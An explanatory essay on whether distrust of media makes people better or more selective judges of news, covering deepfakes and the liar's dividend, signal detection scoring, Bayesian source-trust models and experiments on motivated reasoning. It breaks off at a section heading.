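# Does Distrust of Media Make People Better Judges of What Is True, or Only Readier to Reject What They Dislike?

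## Three kinds of doubt and how to tell them apart

Generalized distrust of media is a low expectation that content is true across the media as a whole, not just in one outlet or story. Propaganda and retouched photographs gave people reasons for it long ago. Artificial intelligence has added another, because people know that software can now produce convincing text, pictures, voices and video of things that never happened. Anyone watching a clip of a politician may wonder whether the politician said those words.

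Researchers in psychology and political communication study how doubt about the media affects what people believe. One possible effect is calibrated skepticism, in which people become more accurate judges. They would still accept strong evidence but look harder at weak evidence, and their overall level of doubt would be roughly what the amount of fabrication warrants.

Distrust might also lead to blanket skepticism, in which people doubt true and false items alike and get no better at telling them apart. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), Travis Ridout, a political scientist who tracks campaign advertising, describes the temptation for voters to decide they no longer know what to believe, and so believe nothing.

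Doubt might instead fall mostly on unwelcome news. Researchers call an item congenial if it fits a person's political side or existing views, and uncongenial if it goes against them. Selective disbelief means doubting uncongenial items more than congenial ones of equal quality, whatever the cause. It could come from motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true, or from a habit of finding stories more plausible when they match one's existing beliefs.

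A single judgement can't show which kind of doubt a person has. If a leaked recording shows a mayor offering a contract for cash, a voter might say it's probably fake because she has noticed that nobody can name the source, because she says that of every recording, or because she voted for the mayor. To find out which, a researcher needs her judgements on many items, both true and false, some welcome to her and some not. The scoring must also separate her ability to tell true from false from her general tendency to call things false.

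### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered by AI, that shows something that did not happen. The label comes from pornography, where early users put celebrities' faces into sex videos. Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), gave the term a wider meaning in *Deep Fakes* and described the possible damage to individuals, elections, diplomacy and public safety.

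One of Chesney and Citron's cases was a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered it to show her tearing up the US Constitution, and the fake went viral. In Chesney and Citron's account, the harm was limited because the original was easy to find, journalists were already watching the story, and the forgery was poor, though many people still believed it.

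Deepfakes can lead people to believe something false, but *Deep Fakes* ends its survey of harms with the opposite danger, that people will reject something true. A person caught on a genuine recording can try to forge evidence that contradicts it, which is risky. It's much easier to call the recording a forgery, and that excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gets by falsely calling true, damaging evidence fake. In the published version, they wrote that it "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public".

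The argument contains two predictions. The first is that a skeptical public will doubt real recordings in general, and the second is that awareness of fakes will give motivated reasoners "a convenient excuse" to ignore what they dislike. General doubt could help any liar with any audience, whereas selective doubt would help a liar mainly among people who were already on the liar's side, since opponents would still believe the recording.

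During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. Thousands of people had been there, and the plane was angled away from them, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explained. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that by the 2026 midterms the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily was telling reporters to expect the main harm to come from such dismissals rather than from successful deception. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether liars really collect this dividend.

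### Scoring skill and suspicion separately

The standard tool is signal detection theory. It comes from studies of perception, in which people had to tell a faint signal from background noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argued for applying it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

The theory assumes that each item gives a reader a stronger or weaker impression of truth. True items give stronger impressions on average, but the ranges for true and false items overlap, since some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound right. The reader therefore needs a cut-off, and calls an item true if its impression is above the cut-off and false if it is below.

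Two percentages then describe everything the reader does. The hit rate, H, is the share of true items the reader accepts as true. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false items the reader accepts as true. (Some studies count a detected fake as the hit instead. That leaves the measure of skill unchanged and flips the sign of the measure of suspicion.)

From H and F come two scores:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

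c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(99%) is about 2.33.

The first score, d' (pronounced "d prime"), measures discernment, or how well a person separates true items from false ones. It is the distance between the average impression that true items leave and the average that false items leave. A reader who accepts 99% of true items and 1% of false ones has a d' of 4.65, which is close to perfect. A reader who accepts both kinds equally often has a d' of 0.

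The second score, c, is the position of the cut-off. It measures response bias, a person's overall tendency to call items true or false regardless of whether they are. It is zero for a reader who leans neither way, positive for one who leans toward "false" and negative for one who leans toward "true". Someone who can't tell true from false at all has a c of −2.33 if they accept 99% of both true and false items, and +2.33 if they accept 1% of both.

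A perfect score makes d' infinite, so researchers adjust rates of 0% and 100% slightly inward before calculating it. The usual version also assumes that impressions of true and false items vary equally around their averages. Many studies instead report a simpler measure of discernment, the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false ones.

### One reader, several kinds of doubt

A reader who accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones has d' = 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05, and c = 0. This means the reader has some skill at telling true items from false ones and no overall lean toward accepting or rejecting them.

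Suppose the reader now hears a great deal about deepfakes. If the result is blanket skepticism, the cut-off rises and skill stays the same. With c at 0.5 and d' still 1.05, the reader accepts about 51% of true items and 15% of false ones. If the warnings instead make the reader more discerning, the gap between the two rates widens. The reader might accept 80% of true items and 20% of false ones, which gives a d' of about 1.68 with c still at 0.

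Selective disbelief has two rows in the table, one for congenial items and one for uncongenial items. The reader still accepts 70% of true congenial items and 30% of false ones. For uncongenial items, c rises to 1, and the reader accepts about 32% of true items and 6% of false ones. The last two columns show the share of all verdicts that are correct when half the items are false and when 5% are.

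| Reader | True items accepted | False items accepted | d' | c | Correct if half are false | Correct if 5% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Blanket skepticism | 51% | 15% | 1.05 | 0.5 | 68% | 53% |
| Better discernment | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Selective disbelief, congenial items | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
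| Selective disbelief, uncongenial items | 32% | 6% | 1.05 | 1 | 63% | 35% |

These rows show two traps for researchers. The first is testing people only on false items. Better discernment cuts belief in those items from 30% to 20%, while blanket skepticism cuts it to 15%, so a reader who has merely become more suspicious appears to have improved more. Researchers have to include true items to see that this reader now rejects about half of those too.

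Averaging across items can also hide partisanship. If half of what the selective reader sees is congenial and half is uncongenial, the reader accepts about 51% of all the true items and 18% of all the false ones, almost the same as the blanket skeptic. A study that doesn't sort its items by political side will therefore report general doubt and miss the partisanship.

The simpler measure of discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is 40 points at the start, 36 under blanket skepticism and about 25 for the selective reader's uncongenial items, although d' is the same in all three rows. A study that relies on the gap can therefore find a loss of discernment when, according to signal detection theory, only the cut-off has shifted.

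Keeping the scores apart can change what a result means. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand concluded from two studies that people fall for fake news more through lazy thinking than through partisan bias. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, whichever party the headlines favoured. Batailler and colleagues rescored the same data and confirmed that reflective people had a higher d'. But they also found that participants were less willing to accept headlines that went against their politics, whether true or false, and that this bias was as strong in reflective participants as in anyone else. Lazy thinking and partisan bias had both affected people's judgments, but they showed up in different scores. Greater skill can also come with greater general suspicion. Reflective people were somewhat more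 inclined to call headlines fake overall, though this was clear in only one of the two studies and in the combined data.

They can also vary separately across a population. In *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026) applied the same split to answers from 19,037 people in 19 countries, who judged claims about Russia and its war in Ukraine in 2022. People who relied on newspapers were better at separating true claims from false ones. Heavier social media use was not linked to that skill, but it was linked to more balanced judgements of pro- and anti-Russian claims. These are correlations, and people choose their own news sources, so the results don't establish that newspapers teach discernment.

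Batailler and colleagues pointed out that a course or a warning about fakes can make people reject more false stories either by improving their discernment or simply by making them distrust the news. They preferred better discernment, and they thought added distrust would be especially harmful if it fell mainly on news people disliked.

### When more doubt is the right response

The table's last two columns differ because of the base rate, the share of items in an environment that are false or fabricated. The original reader correctly judges 70% of true items and 70% of false ones, so their accuracy is 70% in any mix. The blanket skeptic correctly judges 51% of true items and 85% of false ones. When half the items are false, the skeptic's accuracy is 68%, only slightly lower than the original reader's. When only 5% are false, it drops to about 53%, because most items are true and the skeptic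 misjudges almost half of those. When 95% are false, it rises to 83%, well above the original reader's 70%.

So there is no such thing as the right amount of suspicion in the abstract. There is a right amount for a given environment, and it has a formula. Put the average true item at +d'/2 on the scale of impressions and the average false item at −d'/2. An impression of strength x is then e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a true item as from a false one. Multiply that by P(true)/P(false), the odds set by the base rate, and the result is the odds that this particular item is true. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reader should accept the item whenever those odds exceed 1. The tipping point, and so the best cut-off, is

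c = ln(P(false)/P(true)) / d'

With half the items false, the logarithm is 0 and so is the best c. With 5% false and a d' of 1.05, the best c is about −2.8, which is extreme trust. A reader with this cut-off accepts practically every true item and about 99% of the false ones, and is right 95% of the time. No other cut-off does better at this modest d', because when fakes are rare and skill is limited, most of the items that look fake are genuine.

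If the share of false items rises from 5% to 20%, the best c rises from −2.8 to about −1.3, so a sensible reader should become more suspicious even if their skill hasn't improved. In experiments, blanket skepticism appears as a rise in c with d' unchanged. Whether that rise makes people less accurate depends on where c started and on how much of what they see is false. For the reader in the example, a c of 0.5 would be ideal if about 63% of items were false.

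An experiment that shows equal numbers of true and false headlines has a base rate of 50%, which may be far from what its participants meet in daily life. Participants whose cut-off works well in daily life will look gullible in such an experiment, and those who do well in it with a neutral cut-off could be rejecting far too much outside it.

The formula also assumes that the two errors are equally harmful, which is often untrue. If a caller who sounds like a relative asks for money, believing a fake may be much worse than doubting the real relative for five minutes. To account for this difference, the formula needs another term, the logarithm of the harm of believing a falsehood divided by the harm of rejecting a truth. If believing a falsehood is 19 times as harmful, a neutral cut-off is best even when only 5% of items are false. For ordinary news, there is no agreed measure of how harmful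 either mistake is.

### How much is actually fabricated

To apply any of this you need the base rate, and the best current evidence covers only political advertising in the United States, a small part of what people see. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that monitors campaign ads, counted those made or enhanced with AI before the 2026 midterm elections. In late May, its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave a first figure of at least $19.7 million, about 1% of ad spending in congressional and governors' races up to then.

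Spending on AI-generated political ads then grew quickly. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million in early September. By October 11, the total was 220 ads and more than $137 million across 34 states, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The same group had found less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. A tally after the election reached $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cited reporting by the journalism institute Poynter.

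Even the last figure is small compared with total spending on political advertising. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the tracking firm AdImpact projected a total of $11.6 billion for the cycle, so the AI share would be roughly 1.6%.

That percentage is a poor base rate, and it errs in both directions. It misses a lot of AI use. The Wesleyan Media Project found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's observations, and it calls the result an undercount because no federal rule requires advertisers to disclose AI. Only 27% of the ads in the October count carried a disclaimer. Greenwood reports a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI tools at least weekly, often for work that leaves no visible trace, such as drafting scripts.

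But the count also includes many ads that deceive nobody. Some were only enhanced with AI, and Rogelberg notes that some used it in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. At the other extreme, an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, showed a fake version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender.

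Another Talarico ad shows why "fabricated" and "false" need separate counts. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading posts from X. Small letters in a corner identified it as AI-generated, but The American Prospect thought many voters might miss them. PolitiFact reported that the posts were real, so a viewer would be right to conclude that Talarico wrote them but wrong to conclude that he read them on camera. Other ads make false claims using only genuine footage. The share of false claims in political advertising could therefore be far higher than the share of synthetic pictures.

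Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads in the count, and Democrats for 12%. So a viewer who is quicker to suspect AI in one party's ads than in the other's may be partly following the base rate. Unequal doubt is evidence of selective disbelief only when the items are of equal quality, which a study has to arrange because real campaigns don't.

Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the 2024 general election, but warned that the available evidence was limited. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on that year's election results. Javaid (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 2026 in an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Whether ads change votes, how many there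 are, and how they affect trust in real footage are separate questions.

In a Marist poll from March 2026, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. They were right that such content would spread, but the poll didn't estimate how often a given clip is fake, which is what a viewer needs to know. Even if the true share of fabricated ads were 16%, ten times the measured share, the best cut-off for the reader in the worked example would still be about −1.6, well on the trusting side. This assumes that the reader is judging only whether an ad is fabricated and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until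 proven otherwise. The figures so far give little support for treating paid political ads that way. Social media feeds may be different, because anyone can post there for free.

### Discernment is not calibration

Calibrated skepticism is named for calibration, which few experiments on news measure. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often the items are true. For example, 70% of the items they rate as 70% likely to be true are true. Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and a person can have calibration without discernment or the reverse.

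If 70% of the stories on a website are true, a reader who rates every story 70% likely to be true has perfect calibration but no discernment. A second reader, who rates every true story 99% likely to be true and every false one 90%, separates the two kinds without error but is badly calibrated, because none of the stories rated at 90% is true.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, whereas d' does not. Suppose the earlier reader, who accepts 70% of true items and 30% of false ones, feels 70% sure of every verdict. When half the items are false, that confidence is exactly right. When 5% are false, about 98% of the items the reader accepts are true, so 70% is too low for those verdicts. Only about 11% of the items the reader rejects are false, so 70% is far too high for those, even though the reader's ability to tell true items from false ones hasn't changed.

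To measure this, researchers have to ask people for probabilities and check them against the facts. Most studies of news judgement ask a simpler question. Pennycook and Rand, for example, asked participants how accurate each headline was to the best of their knowledge, and a verbal rating gives no percentage to compare with the truth. Most of the evidence on distrust therefore concerns discernment and response bias. Even when a warning raises d' in an experiment, researchers may not know whether the people who heard it are now surer of their verdicts than they should be.

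## Why distrust could lead to either careful or selective doubt

Suppose two people distrust the media equally, and both hear the recording of the mayor offering a contract for cash. One already thought the mayor was corrupt and the other didn't. They may well disagree about whether the recording is real, perhaps because one of them wants the mayor to be innocent. But they could also disagree if neither cared about the mayor and both reasoned flawlessly from what they believed before. More hopefully, distrust might make both of them stop and think of explanations they would otherwise have missed.

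### Unequal doubt without any motive

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. When the evidence is a news report, the likelihood ratio depends on how much the person trusts the source.

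The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model of such trust in 2003. A source is informative with probability r, and an informative source asserts a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An uninformative source asserts the claim with probability q whatever the truth. The likelihood ratio of a report that asserts the claim is then

[r + (1 − r)q] / [(1 − r)q]

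The numerator is the chance of hearing the report if the claim is true, in which case either kind of source might make it. The denominator is the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false, in which case only an uninformative source would make it.

Let q be 0.5, so that an uninformative source is no better than a coin toss. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.05, or 19, for a reader who gives the source a 90% chance of being informative, and 0.75/0.25, or 3, for one who gives it a 50% chance. The table shows how two readers respond to the same report at three levels of trust. The believer starts 80% sure of the claim, and the doubter 20% sure.

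| Trust in the source before the report (r) | Likelihood ratio | Believer's confidence in the claim afterwards | Doubter's confidence in the claim afterwards | Believer's trust in the source afterwards | Doubter's trust in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 99% | 83% | 94% | 78% |
| 50% | 3 | 92% | 43% | 62% | 29% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 83% | 23% | 15% | 4% |

When trust is high, the report is almost decisive, and both readers accept the claim. When they give the source only a 50% chance of being reliable, the believer ends up 92% sure that the claim is true and the doubter 43%. If a researcher asked them to choose, the believer would say "true" and the doubter "false". This is selective disbelief, yet neither reader wanted the claim to be true or false. They relied more on what they already believed because they trusted the source less. The political scientist Jonathan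 Ladd found the same reliance on prior beliefs among Americans who distrust the news media.

The readers also end up disagreeing about the source. If h is a reader's starting confidence in the claim, the chance that the source was informative, given its report, is rh / [rh + (1 − r)q]. If both readers start with 50% trust in the source, the believer's trust rises to 62% and the doubter's falls to 29%, because the doubter thinks an uninformative source was more likely to make the report. With q at 0.5, a reader's trust rises if they thought the claim more likely than not and falls if they thought it less likely. So someone who calls an outlet unreliable because it keeps reporting implausible things may be reasoning correctly.

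People do reason roughly like this. In *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content*, Collins and colleagues (2018) found that participants spontaneously lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim. They also gave less weight to messages from sources they considered unreliable.

In this model, a single report never drives the two readers further apart. Their beliefs start 60 percentage points apart and end 16 points apart under high trust, 49 under middling trust and almost 60 under low trust. Contradictory reports can drive them apart if they trust different outlets. Suppose one outlet asserts a claim and another denies it. A reader who starts 60% sure of the claim trusts the first outlet at 90% and the second at 50%, while a reader who starts 40% sure trusts the first at 50% and the second at 90%. After both reports, the first reader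 is about 90% sure of the claim and the second about 10%. If each had trusted the two outlets equally, the reports would have cancelled out and left their beliefs unchanged.

The result also depends on q, the probability that an uninformative source would make this particular claim. A channel that favours one party might run a damaging story about the other party's candidate whether or not it was true. With trust at 50% and q at 0.9, the doubter's confidence rises only from 20% to about 35%. If the same story came from a channel friendly to the candidate, q might be 0.1, and the doubter's confidence would rise to about 73%. Someone who dismisses attacks from hostile media but believes damaging admissions from friendly media may therefore simply be considering how likely each source was to make the claim if it were false.

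None of this guarantees accuracy. Extra doubt about surprising reports will protect people from hoaxes if the doubter's 20% rests on real knowledge of the subject, but it will preserve their mistakes if that figure comes from years of slanted coverage. Careful doubt also requires people to trust different sources to different degrees. If one outlet is informative 90% of the time and another 10%, a reader with generalized distrust who puts both at 50% will treat their reports as equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. The correct ratios are 19 and 1.2, so the reader underreacts to the good outlet, overreacts to the bad one, and loses information that could have helped separate true stories from false ones.

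People who only partly trust evidence can easily look biased to others. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who combines the accuracy claimed for a piece of evidence with a private view of how that evidence came about. The more they trust the claimed accuracy, the more weight they give it. An observer who fully accepted the claimed accuracy would think this person was ignoring good evidence, even though they were correctly applying Bayes' rule to evidence they only partly trusted.

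### Different standards of proof

Motivated reasoning could produce much the same pattern for a different reason. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote in 1991 that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. A little supporting evidence is enough to answer yes to the first question, and almost any claim has some, while a single flaw is enough to answer no to the second. In signal detection terms, people set a higher cut-off for unwelcome claims because of what they want to be true.

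The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one in which people thought they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The researchers told some people that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

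In another experiment, unrelated to health, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something good. Those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to an account quoted by Decision Science News.

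It is reasonable to check an unwelcome news story for a date and a named source, and doing so will catch some fakes. But the same person lets welcome fakes through unchecked. Motivated scrutiny could therefore make people better at telling true from false in news they dislike without helping them judge news they like. A study that tested people only on stories they disliked might then conclude that distrust had made them better judges overall.

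Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argued that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct reasons that seem respectable. Generalized distrust can supply such a reason. People who dislike a video but can't find anything wrong with it may have to accept it, unless knowing about deepfakes gives them the excuse that Chesney and Citron warned of. Distrust would then do most harm among people who already had a motive to disbelieve but had lacked an argument.

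But the medical experiment doesn't prove that wishes were responsible. People who feel well have some reason to think they don't have a dangerous deficiency, so a bad result would surprise them more than a good one. Even a careful Bayesian would want to repeat a surprising test.

### Distrust as a prompt to consider alternatives

Some psychologists expect distrust to make people think more flexibly, because a person who suspects deception has a reason to wonder what else might be true. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004), in *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, tested whether this happens automatically, before people have worked out how to deal with a possible liar.

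Schul and colleagues started from the finding that people recognise a word faster if they have just seen another with a similar meaning, so "temporary" helps them recognise "transitory". They added a cue to distrust, such as an untrustworthy-looking face, and measured how quickly participants could tell that a string of letters was a real word. After the cue, the effect reversed. Participants recognised "transitory" faster if they had just seen "permanent", because distrust had brought the opposite idea to mind. In the three experiments, the researchers found signs of this even when the reason for distrust was not meaningfully related to the message, and even when participants had no chance to prepare a response.

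Later experiments connected distrust with more useful habits. Distrustful participants relied less on stereotypes and came up with more unusual solutions to creative problems. They were also better at looking for evidence against their own ideas. A standard test asks people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and try only examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12, so they never discover that the real rule is any three increasing numbers. Distrustful participants were more likely to try examples that should fail if their guess was right, which can show them that the guess is wrong.

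If distrust of the media worked this way, it could protect people from their own prejudices, even when the news is welcome. But these results may not carry over to the media. Schul and colleagues measured how quickly people recognised single words, and thinking of "permanent" for a fraction of a second is very different from judging a story correctly. They also created only a brief suspicion, whereas distrust of the media is often an opinion that people have held for years. People with such an opinion may already have an answer, such as "they always lie about our side", and so have no need to think of alternatives.

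In the number puzzle, the experimenter also tells participants whether the three numbers they propose fit the rule. Someone scrolling through headlines who wonders whether a story is false usually gets no such answer. Considering that a story might be false makes people less certain of true stories as well as false ones, so without a way to check, a distrustful frame of mind could just as easily produce blanket skepticism.

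### Separating motives from prior beliefs

People who want a mayor to be innocent usually also believe the mayor is innocent, and either the wish or the belief could lead them to doubt a recording that suggests guilt. Their doubt alone therefore doesn't show whether motive or prior belief caused it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this problem undermines two of the most common experiments in the field.

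Tappin and colleagues discussed two kinds of experiment. In the first, which they called outcome switching, researchers describe the same study to everyone but reverse its conclusion for half the participants. If people find fault with the study only when it goes against their party, researchers often infer motivated reasoning. In the second, party cues, researchers keep the information the same and change which party endorses it. Tappin and colleagues pointed out that both treatments change more than motivation, even though participants are randomly assigned. A different conclusion also fits a person's prior beliefs better or worse, and people may learn something about the quality of the information from which party endorses it.

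In the earlier table, with trust at 50%, the believer and the doubter ended up 33 percentage points apart on whether the source was informative, though neither wanted a particular conclusion. A researcher who saw such a gap between Democrats and Republicans couldn't tell how much of it came from what they wanted to be true and how much from what they already expected.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by ensuring that each message was, by the recipient's own beliefs, equally likely to be true or false. In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed responses from 987 who passed his attention checks. They answered factual questions on nine politically charged topics, including crime, climate change, racial discrimination and refugees. In one question, he told them that the rate of murder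 and manslaughter was 54 per million in 2008, the year before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate in 2016.

Each participant gave a median guess, a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from one of two sources, "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that the message came from True News, and more accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

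A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from such a message. She has given her median, so she thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower. True News would tell her it's higher only if it were, and Fake News only if it were lower, so she thinks each has a 50% chance of sending that message. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her opinion of the source should be the same after either message.

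Thaler modelled motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule, written here in terms of log odds:

log odds after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (motive to think the message true − motive to think it false)

For a Bayesian, φ is zero. In this experiment the log likelihood ratio is also zero, so any systematic difference between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the last term. Participants rated messages that favoured their own party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that favoured the other party. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. A second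 experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

Participants were also poor at telling true news from false on political topics. They trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, which is worse than chance. People who guessed too high on a question tended to want a high answer. For them, the false message was that the answer was higher still, and the true message was that it was lower. This pattern did not appear on the neutral questions.

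Thaler also checked other explanations for the bias. Even if participants thought that Fake News sent random messages rather than false ones, a Bayesian would still learn nothing about the source. The half of participants who gave a second guess after the message were more likely to move it in their party's direction, which suggests that they believed their answers and weren't just cheering for their party. The one-third of participants who were told at the start that the two sources were equally likely were about as biased as the rest.

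This is good evidence that motives affect which sources people trust, but it doesn't show that motives explain most partisan disagreement about news. Nine points is a modest gap, and Thaler found it by removing everything else that normally affects a judgement, including the outlet's reputation, the details of the story and any difference in what people expected to hear.

Researchers can also create a motive in an experiment. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, showed participants a coloured ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns and asked how likely it was that the ball came from urn X. The urns' contents had two possible versions, so the same ball could be evidence for either urn, depending on which version was in use. In some rounds participants earned more if the answer was X, which gave them a reason to hope for X without making it more likely.

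The extra money raised participants' stated belief in X by only 1.7 points on average. More than 60% of them weighed both versions, as Bayes' rule requires, and their beliefs hardly changed. About 17% instead picked whichever version best fitted the ball and reasoned as if it were certainly correct, and their beliefs moved by 8.4 points. Hoping for an outcome can make such a person switch explanations, which changes their belief sharply. A news report also has competing explanations, for example that the outlet is honest or that it is inventing things. If Qiao's result extends to news, wishes would most influence people who settle on one explanation and ignore the other. But the experiment used coloured balls, and it is not known whether people reason the same way about political news.

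Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that used realistic political information. They relied on the fact that a Bayesian would reach the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrived in. A motive, however, can bias only how people interpret evidence they see after they acquire the motive. So if knowing their party's position makes people read arguments with more bias, learning that position first should affect them more than learning it last.

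In Little and Nunnari's first study, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals that politicians from both parties had supported and opposed, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democratic or Republican supporters. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, more than twice the effect of reading an argument in favour. But it made no difference whether participants saw the endorsement before or after the argument; the estimates ruled out an increase in support of more than about one point from seeing it first. Participants appeared to treat their party's endorsement as useful information and still read the arguments fairly.

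The second study, with another 1,500 people, assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 points more likely to support the proposal if they had to argue for it than against it. The difference was nearly 12 points among those who learned their side before reading. Having to defend a position did change how people handled the evidence, even though nobody had mentioned a party.

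Little and Nunnari concluded that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than people think and arises mainly when people are arguing. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) also rejects the idea that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Thaler's results contradict this less than they might seem to, because his questions concerned subjects the parties had fought over for years, whereas Little and Nunnari needed proposals without a strong party label. Little and Nunnari's test also can't detect wishes that shaped a person's beliefs before the experiment began. For media distrust, their result suggests people may be more even-handed when reading alone than when defending their side in a comment thread.

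In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and his colleagues compared people's political beliefs after new evidence with what an unbiased Bayesian would have believed. They found little sign that analytic thinking increased political bias, and more analytic people ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. These results run against the expectation that intelligence or education makes motivated reasoning worse because clever people are good at inventing reasons.

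### Paying people to be accurate

Paying people for correct answers is another way to separate wishes from beliefs. Offering a dollar shouldn't change much if people reject a true headline because they sincerely think it's false, but it gives them a reason to try harder if they reject it because they don't want it to be true or can't be bothered to think.

Psychologists ran four experiments of this kind with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 real headlines, eight true and eight false, half more believable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. It also cut the partisan gap by 31%. This gap is the difference between how many headlines people accepted from the half more believable to their own party and how many they accepted from the other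 half.

Most of the improvement came from true headlines that people disliked. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these, and paid participants accepted 52%. Belief in false headlines hardly changed, whichever side the headlines favoured. People had been rejecting unwelcome truths that they could recognise, and a small reward corrected some of these mistakes. Such mistakes would help a liar who calls real evidence fake.

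In the second experiment, the researchers paid some participants to identify headlines that their own party would like, which is close to what social media rewards people for doing. This made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In the fourth experiment, the researchers replaced payment for accuracy with a short text saying that most people value accuracy, along with a promise of feedback. Acceptance of true but unwelcome headlines rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% when participants were paid for accuracy. This increase makes it less likely that the paid participants were only guessing what fact-checkers would say, since the group that read the text wasn't paid to agree with fact-checkers.

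Paying participants doesn't identify a motive as precisely as Thaler's design does, because payment encourages effort as well as honesty. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline. Some unpaid participants may also have called a headline false to support their party while knowing it was true, so payment may have changed answers without changing beliefs. About 70% of the partisan gap remained when participants were paid. Sincere differences in prior belief could explain all of that remainder, but so could motives too strong for a dollar to overcome.

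## How people judge true and false news

Most experiments on news judgement include a control group that rates true and false stories without payment, warnings or training. These ratings show how people judge news when no one is trying to change how they judge it. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from such groups, taken from 67 articles and covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Nearly all the stories had circulated as real news.

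Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 results. On average, the mean ratings of true and false items were 1.12 standard deviations apart, a measure called Cohen's d. (It resembles d', but researchers calculate d' from hits and false alarms.) If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a true item will be higher than one of a false item about 79% of the time.

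Most people showed some ability to tell true news from false. Pfänder and Altay had every individual rating from 42,074 participants, and about 80% of these participants rated true items higher on average than false ones.

### A small lean toward disbelief

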